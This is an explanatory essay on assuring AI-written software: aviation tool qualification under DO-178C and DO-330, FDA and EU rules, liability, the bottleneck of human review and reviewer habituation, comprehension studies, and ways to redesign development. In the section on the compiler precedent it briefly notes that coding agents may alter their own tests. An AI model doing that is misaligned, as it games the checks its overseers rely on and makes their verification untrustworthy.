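A company that writes its own assurance case also chooses how much evidence is enough. Civil aviation leaves less of that choice to the developer. Its main guidance on airborne software is DO-178C, published in 2011. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still lists it as the current version. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets airworthiness rules.

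DO-178C sorts software by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical and has the most demanding objectives, while Level E has none. The objectives include showing that the source code follows coding standards, traces back to requirements, and is accurate and consistent. Some objectives, particularly at Levels A and B, require independence, which means that someone other than an item's author must verify it.

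Checking that the reviewer is not the author is a poor test of independence for AI models, because a second session of the same model may miss the same errors as the first. Measuring the correlation between their errors would be a better test.

Holloway and Graydon rewrote the reasoning implicit in DO-178C as an explicit assurance case, and found its warrants difficult to discern. When code goes unread, this makes human checks hard to replace, because it is unclear what they contributed. They also found that DO-178C relies heavily on the system requirements and on a separate safety process, so it has the same weakness as the payment company's case.

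DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods, including proof, to meet some of that standard's objectives. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that DO-333 emphasizes sound methods, which never report a false property as proved. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced unit testing of safety-critical code with proof, starting with the A400M, A380 and A350. Airbus hasn't published its savings, though industry surveys suggest that 30 to 50 percent is typical.

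Even a sound proof has assumptions. One example in the 2021 review is Frama-C, a verification tool whose unit proofs assume that no calculation overflows and no pointer is invalid. Developers have to establish those facts in some other way.

### When a tool replaces a person

DO-330 covers the tools that developers use to write and check airborne software. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires, unless someone verifies its output (AFuzion, *DO-330 Introduction*). *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) states that qualification aims to provide assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

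How much evidence a tool needs depends on its job and on the level of the software. Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1) is the strictest:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and the result also justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
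| Checks something, and the result counts only for that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent that wrote Level A software would need TQL-1 qualification if nobody verified its output, and it is hard to see how a large language model could meet that standard. But if people or qualified tools verify everything the agent writes, the agent needs no qualification. A developer's best option is therefore to leave the agent unqualified and gather strong evidence about whatever checks its work.

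Suppose an AI reviewer replaces the person who checks Level A code against a coding standard. The reviewer would be qualified at Tool Qualification Level 5 (TQL-5) if its result counted only for that check. The developer would have to specify what the reviewer must detect, install a particular version where it will be used, and test it there. For example, the standard might forbid division without first checking for zero. If the developer planted 3,000 violations of this rule and the reviewer found them all, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar violations.

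This seems achievable, but ordinary analysis tools already do it, and they produce the same result every time. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), for example, describes using one to check code against standards and look for inaccuracies. An AI reviewer would be more useful for the parts of review that need judgement, but no finite set of tests can confirm that it meets a requirement to "find anything wrong". AI reviewers have also missed most of the known faults in several benchmarks of ordinary software.

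If the AI reviewer's approval also allowed the developer to drop some tests, the reviewer would need to be qualified to TQL-4 at Levels A and B. Pothon explains that the tool's requirements must then describe all of its functions, and someone must verify that the tool complies with them. Nobody can write requirements that complete for a general language model. A new version of the model would also need an impact analysis. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), requalification depends on whether a change affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. It is hard to show that new weights leave that relationship unaffected.

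A proof checker would be easier to qualify because it has one clear job and gives repeatable answers. The developer could test it on thousands of deliberately broken proofs. If the proofs replaced tests at Level A or B, the checker would probably need TQL-4, but the developer could feasibly describe all its functions. The AI that finds the proofs could change every day without affecting the checker's qualification, though people would still have to review the specification.

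*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about one formal verification tool, lists other requirements for qualification: a requirements document, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and control over which version developers use. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. This is a burden for a research tool that changes often, but less so for a checker with one fixed job, which could stay the same for years.

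### The FDA's more flexible approach

The US Food and Drug Administration leaves more of the method to companies. Its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers computers and automated data processing systems, including AI tools, that companies use to produce medical devices or run their quality management systems. It does not cover the design and development of software that is itself a medical device, so it applies to a program that controls a pacemaker factory but not to the pacemaker's own software. It also usually excludes general business software, such as email.

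The guidance is nonbinding, but manufacturers must still validate the software it covers by law. They identify foreseeable failures and assess whether any could cause a quality problem that compromises safety. If so, the software poses a high process risk and needs more evidence. Manufacturers can choose from several methods, including exploratory testing, in which testers design tests as they go.

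Two examples show how removing a human check affects the risk rating. In both, a system orders materials and delivers them to a production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate, because that person should reject a wrong delivery. If the system also does the checking, the manufacturer rates the risk as high. The FDA does not forbid the second arrangement, but it expects evidence in proportion to the potential harm to patients.

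### European rules on AI

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is still developing its rules on machine learning. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, with comments open until 12 August.

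EASA's principle for AI tools is already close to that of DO-330. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. It said that if people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. It added that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested asking applicants whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

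The EU has delayed the AI Act's broader rules on human oversight, which require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. Rules for AI inside regulated products follow in 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

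These duties concern AI systems in use, so they would not normally require anyone to read an ordinary payment program just because an AI wrote it. The EU's product-security law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to requiring this. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of connected products, including software, to assess security risks, fix vulnerabilities, and regularly test and review security, but it doesn't specify that a person must read the code. Most of its duties apply from December 2027.

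### When nobody read the failing code

In aviation, the applicant is responsible for doing the planned checks and producing the evidence, whoever or whatever wrote the software. Responsibility is less clear elsewhere. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses StrongDM, a company whose rules forbid people to review code, and asks who would be liable if a subtle error caused the company's security software to fail. It suggests that the liable party could be the engineers who designed the process, the company whose AI model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product.

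The commentary's conclusion that nobody knows who is liable is probably too pessimistic. The customer's contract is usually with the seller, and sellers are routinely responsible for products they did not inspect in every detail. Deciding what counts as reasonable care is harder.

American courts sometimes approach that question with a rule that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if

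B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a person can review a 60-line change in 18 minutes, at a cost of $30. If the change affects refunds, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that reading it would prevent a $200,000 loss, the review saves an expected $200, so skipping it looks careless. If the change only removes dead code and the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected saving is $2, and skipping the review looks reasonable.

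A company would need evidence for its value of P, such as audits of changes that people did not review. The rule can also count against a company that relies only on human reviewers. If an AI review costs 50 cents and would have caught the fault, failing to run one may be careless. It is uncertain how courts will apply this reasoning to code that nobody read.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, which is a practical reason to keep a good assurance case. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so a customer charged twice would usually have to rely on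 a contract or other law.

Someone has to sign the release. A person who has not read the code can't honestly vouch for each line, but can vouch for the specification, confirm that the planned checks ran, and explicitly accept each remaining doubt. The signature is meaningful only if the signer has enough time to examine the assurance argument and the authority to stop the release.

The Stanford commentary points out that contracts for software made without human review still contain the usual "as is" disclaimers, and that no industry standard defines an adequate score on StrongDM's scenario tests. It suggests that vendors could instead offer warranties tied to how much their scenarios cover or how closely their simulated services match the real ones. No vendor had done so when the commentary appeared, partly because insurers had no category for software that nobody had reviewed.

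## Arguments for and against redesigning the process

A company can add the methods covered so far to its existing process, build a new process around them, or keep its existing process unchanged and produce less code. The table shows the simplest form of each option, although a large company might choose different options for different software.

| | Slow production to match review | Add automated layers | Rebuild around specifications and evidence |
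|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | Product managers and developers, mostly in ordinary language | The same people, who also turn recurring rules into automatic checks | People who know what users need, with agents drafting the formal versions |
| Who may release a change | The author, once a colleague approves it | The author after a colleague's approval if the change is risky, otherwise an automatic rule | A named person who accepts the evidence |
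| What people still read | Every change | Risky changes and a sample of the rest | Specifications, the argument for release, and reports of failures |

Meta's RADAR is an example of adding layers, while StrongDM's software factory comes close to a full rebuild.

### What teams say they are doing

For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how they control AI-written code. The five were among 50 people who had answered a survey of a Swiss university's computer science alumni in late 2025. Stolze analysed the interviews alone, using ChatGPT to help translate and summarise them, and then discussed the preliminary findings with four of the five.

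The interviewees had spread review across three layers, which Stolze and Strässle call "layered supervision". Specifications and instruction files guide the agent before it writes anything. Tests and other automatic checks then block code that breaks a rule. People concentrate on questions that neither layer can settle, such as whether the design will be easy to maintain. The same rule often appears in two layers. For example, an instruction file might allow only the payment module to change payment records, and an automatic check would catch an agent that ignored this rule.

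One interviewee estimated that two thirds of the time now goes into refining specifications. All five interviewees rejected fully autonomous development, though one said that a short-lived prototype might need no close reading, but that people must understand every statement in a database migration. An engineering manager described a project in which, for months, AI-written changes piled up faster than the team could review them. The team eventually had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature.

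Five people are too few to show how common any of this is, and one of them later became a co-author of the paper. Only 13 of the 50 survey respondents used instruction files. The study relies on self-reports and did not measure whether the layers prevented defects.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) drew on a much wider range of sources in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to pick out those about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders then labelled the passages, one reading neutrally, one critically and one appreciatively, and supported each label with a quotation. The researchers used these labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 26 factors and 67 causal relationships between them.

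The map includes a vicious circle in which a heavier load makes people read less closely, so they learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing it. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' skill and on how the team organises its work. For instance, practitioners disagree about whether formal review rules cause delay. Such rules should shorten the wait if they send only risky changes to a person, and lengthen it if they send every change.

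These arguments are hypotheses drawn from online discussions. Enthusiasts and vendors write more than their share of those discussions, AI may have written some of them, and an opinion can be widely repeated without being tested. The map is most useful as a list of things to measure.

### Can reading keep up?

The main argument for redesign is that coding agents can multiply the amount of code while the hours available for reading it stay much the same. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this by comparing software firms before and after they adopted AI tools. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports figures from the paper's November update, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, the number of changes rose by 35.7 percent and the time from submission to approval rose by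 56.1 percent. Hiring more reviewers would not quickly solve this, because people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews.

Yet Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent. Reviewers wrote more comments on each change, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had earlier written that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, now describes it as a working safeguard under heavy load. Woodruff also points out that the data come from firms that pay for engineering analytics and may be unusually disciplined, and that bug reports do not measure outages.

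Human review became thinner at the company that He and colleagues studied, perhaps because the company's output grew so much. Moving engineers from writing code to reviewing it can add only a limited amount of review capacity. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week coding and 8 reviewing. If agents took over all the coding and the engineer spent all 28 hours on review, the engineer could read 3.5 times as much as before. At the company studied, the growth in the number and typical size of changes suggests that each reviewer already faced about 3.6 times as many lines.

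Supporters of redesign also argue that approval from someone who has only skimmed the code gives false assurance to the people who rely on it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' changes. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on the code fell by 22 percent. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which suggests that better agents were not the cause. However, some reviewers may have learned which kinds of change they could trust.

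Other evidence points the opposite way. In public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if more changes now get a review but each review is less thorough. In the same data, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer does not.

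The remaining argument for redesign is that engineers' attention does more good when they decide what software should do than when they read each change. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews 23 studies and proposes that engineers concentrate on stating intent, designing verification, coordinating agents and taking responsibility for the result. An hour spent deciding what should happen when a customer presses "pay" twice can protect every later version of a program, while reading one change for an hour protects only that change. But this argument assumes people can review specifications more reliably than code, which experts dispute. Agarwal and colleagues' sources also suggest that reviewers who look mainly at intent and design lose touch with the code even when they review carefully.

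### The compiler precedent

Programmers have stopped reading one kind of code before. Few people now check by hand the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Ferris and Bonilla trace the change from 1957, when the FORTRAN system replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code. Other kinds of assurance followed:

| Year | Method | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Proof of a very small compiler | Every arithmetic expression in a simple language |
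| 1973 | Conformance test suite | A fixed set of programs written to exercise the language |
| 1998 | Translation validation | One compiled program, against its own source code |
| 2009 | Verified compiler | Every program, for the parts of the compiler that the proof covers |
| 2011 | Random differential testing | Random programs, which should give the same results with every compiler |

Programmers relied on compilers for decades before anyone verified a realistic one, which counts against the view that proof must come first. Their confidence probably came in large part from shared use. Thousands of people ran the same compiler, it usually translated the same program in the same way each time, and a fault that one user reported could be fixed for everyone. A program that an agent writes for a single company gets far less of this scrutiny.

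A compiler also has a defined input language. The source code of `largest` specifies exactly what to do at each step, whereas the request in English did not specify what to do with an empty list. Differential testing would show that two agents had handled that case differently, but not which program the user wanted. Ferris and Bonilla add that agents work in changing environments and may alter their own tests. And programmers who stopped reading machine code still read source code, which, unlike a request in English, determines what the program does.

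The compiler precedent is much stronger when people have approved a formal specification. The agent's task is then closer to a compiler's, and a proof checker can validate each result, as in translation validation. It is then reasonable not to read the code to check the properties covered by the specification. The precedent doesn't justify the same trust in the earlier step, in which an agent works out what someone meant.

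### Losing the understanding

Opponents of redesign fear that nobody will understand the code well enough to repair a system quickly if its monitors fail and the agents' own repairs make matters worse.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half the students were randomly assigned an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions.

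| Question | Correct with the agent (%) | Correct with the chatbot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70 | 79 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59 | 96 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63 | 86 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74 | 75 |

Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent's better starting code raised scores on this task by about 18 percentage points, while poorer understanding lowered them by about 20.

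The largest gap in the table may reflect memory more than understanding, since people recognise what they typed. The result for the question about purpose is more worrying. The groups hardly differed in predicting the effect of a change, which is probably the task closest to diagnosing a fault, although Balepur and colleagues suspect that those questions were too easy. The study also compares prompting an agent with writing code, but conventional reviewers do not write the code they review either. Within the agent group, the seven students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, while the six who accepted them automatically averaged 62 percent. The seven also had stronger backgrounds, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84 percent.

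A second experiment found a smaller loss. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chat. The participants then looked for faults that the researchers had planted in both. On average, they found 11 percent more of the faults in the code they had written alone and finished the search 20 percent faster. Those who had relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task did worst. Neither experiment involved a large system or an emergency months later, when even the original author may have forgotten a lot.

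One reply is that people can rebuild their understanding when they need it. Alenezi describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers, in which AI help cut the median time to complete a task by 30.7 percent. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and the researchers found no significant difference in speed or quality compared with developers extending code written without AI. So AI-assisted code need not be harder for a newcomer to change. That is reassuring for routine maintenance, but engineers may not have time to study the code during an outage.

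Keeping the old process does not guarantee that engineers understand the code either. Kerner reports that only 26 percent of the surveyed engineers and engineering leaders were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that rebuilds its process could instead practise for emergencies, for example by breaking a copy of the system and timing how long its staff take to repair it without agents. This exercise could reveal that staff can no longer repair the system themselves, which the company's other evidence would not show.

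### Shared faults and gradual change

Another objection is that automated layers may share blind spots. Supporters of redesign can reply that a process built around proofs, real measurements and restricted permissions relies less on models agreeing with one another. But these safeguards can still fail together, as they did for the payment service with the mistaken definition of an order.

Gradual change lets a company run a new check alongside human review and compare what each one catches. Once the company has removed the human reviewers, it has much less to compare the new check with. Woodruff warns that approval times fall whether a company gives reviewers better tools or just lowers its standards, and that a dashboard doesn't show which of these happened.

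However, the existing review step may be weaker than its defenders assume. According to Kerner, only 14 percent of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that adds checks around a vaguely defined review step may have more alarms to answer and still not know what an approval means.

### Slowing production

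Slowing production is simple, though companies rarely present it as a plan. A team could forbid agents to start new work while too many changes are waiting for review. Suppose ten people each review 200 lines an hour for eight hours a week, or 16,000 lines in total. If agents write 20,000 lines a week, the queue grows by 4,000 lines a week, and after six months it holds more than six weeks of reading. As long as a person has to read every change, the extra code does not reach users any sooner, so the team loses very little by limiting it.

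The main disadvantage of keeping the current process is that requiring a person to read everything limits output. *AI编程工具催生“代码大爆炸”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes a financial technology company whose output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines a month, leaving a backlog of more than a million unreviewed lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading the new output would take 1,250 hours a month, up from 125. To read it all with the same staff, the company would have to give up most of the increase.

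Chen and Stratton's model gives a rough estimate of how much slow review could limit software output across the industry. According to Woodruff's account of the model, output would rise by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then level off if review continued at its present pace. If review sped up as much as coding, output would rise by 341.4 percent, to about 2.8 times the level in the slower scenario. Such a five-year projection is very uncertain, and Demirer and colleagues' figures on app use suggest that more software is not always more useful.

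A company that wants to slow down may fear that its rivals won't. Customers see new features at once but may not discover a lack of careful review for years. Rules that apply to every competitor reduce this pressure. In aviation, for example, no manufacturer can get ahead by skipping the required evidence. Without such rules, a company can more easily slow down in areas where customers already ask about reliability.

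Companies may also not want to be seen slowing down. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by less senior staff. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Such a rule would tie output to the available hours of senior engineers, whose time is scarcest.

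The strongest objection to limiting output is that it could delay security fixes. Huxiu reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with AI, uncovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Attackers may find the same flaws with similar models, so users remain exposed while a fix waits in a queue. But a company could let fixes go first and make new features wait. If each fix had 60 lines, reading 10,000 of them would take about 3,000 hours, shared among many projects.

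Small volunteer projects are less able to do this. Huxiu also reports that the founder of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its six-year-old programme that rewarded people for reporting flaws, because the project could not cope with a flood of poor AI-generated contributions. Limiting its own output would not have helped curl, since these contributions came from outside the project.

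### When each course is strongest

Slowing production makes most sense when mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, only a few people know the code, and nobody can state the requirements precisely. A hospital's medication system could be one example. A company that slows production also has to keep time free for urgent fixes, and it should check that reviewers really read what they approve, perhaps by planting a few faults. If they only skim, the company delivers software later and gains little safety.

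Adding layers of checks suits a company with a large existing codebase, many small changes, and good records of which changes caused problems. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees doubted that his team's practices, developed on modern and consistent code, would work on systems that had grown over many years. In such systems, human knowledge fills gaps that no instruction file covers. The layers should provide different kinds of evidence, and people should keep reading a random sample of the changes that pass the automatic checks.

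A rebuild is most promising for software with a stable purpose that people can state precisely and check in more than one way. A compression library such as lean-zip is a good candidate. Even then, the company needs people who can judge the specification, monitors that measure the right outcome, and staff who have shown that they can restore the system without the agents that built it.

An online shop could reasonably use all three approaches at once. It might let agents rewrite its image compression code freely, provided each version comes with a proof and passes a set of tests. It might use layered checks for its product pages, and release changes to its refund code only as fast as two experienced people can read them.
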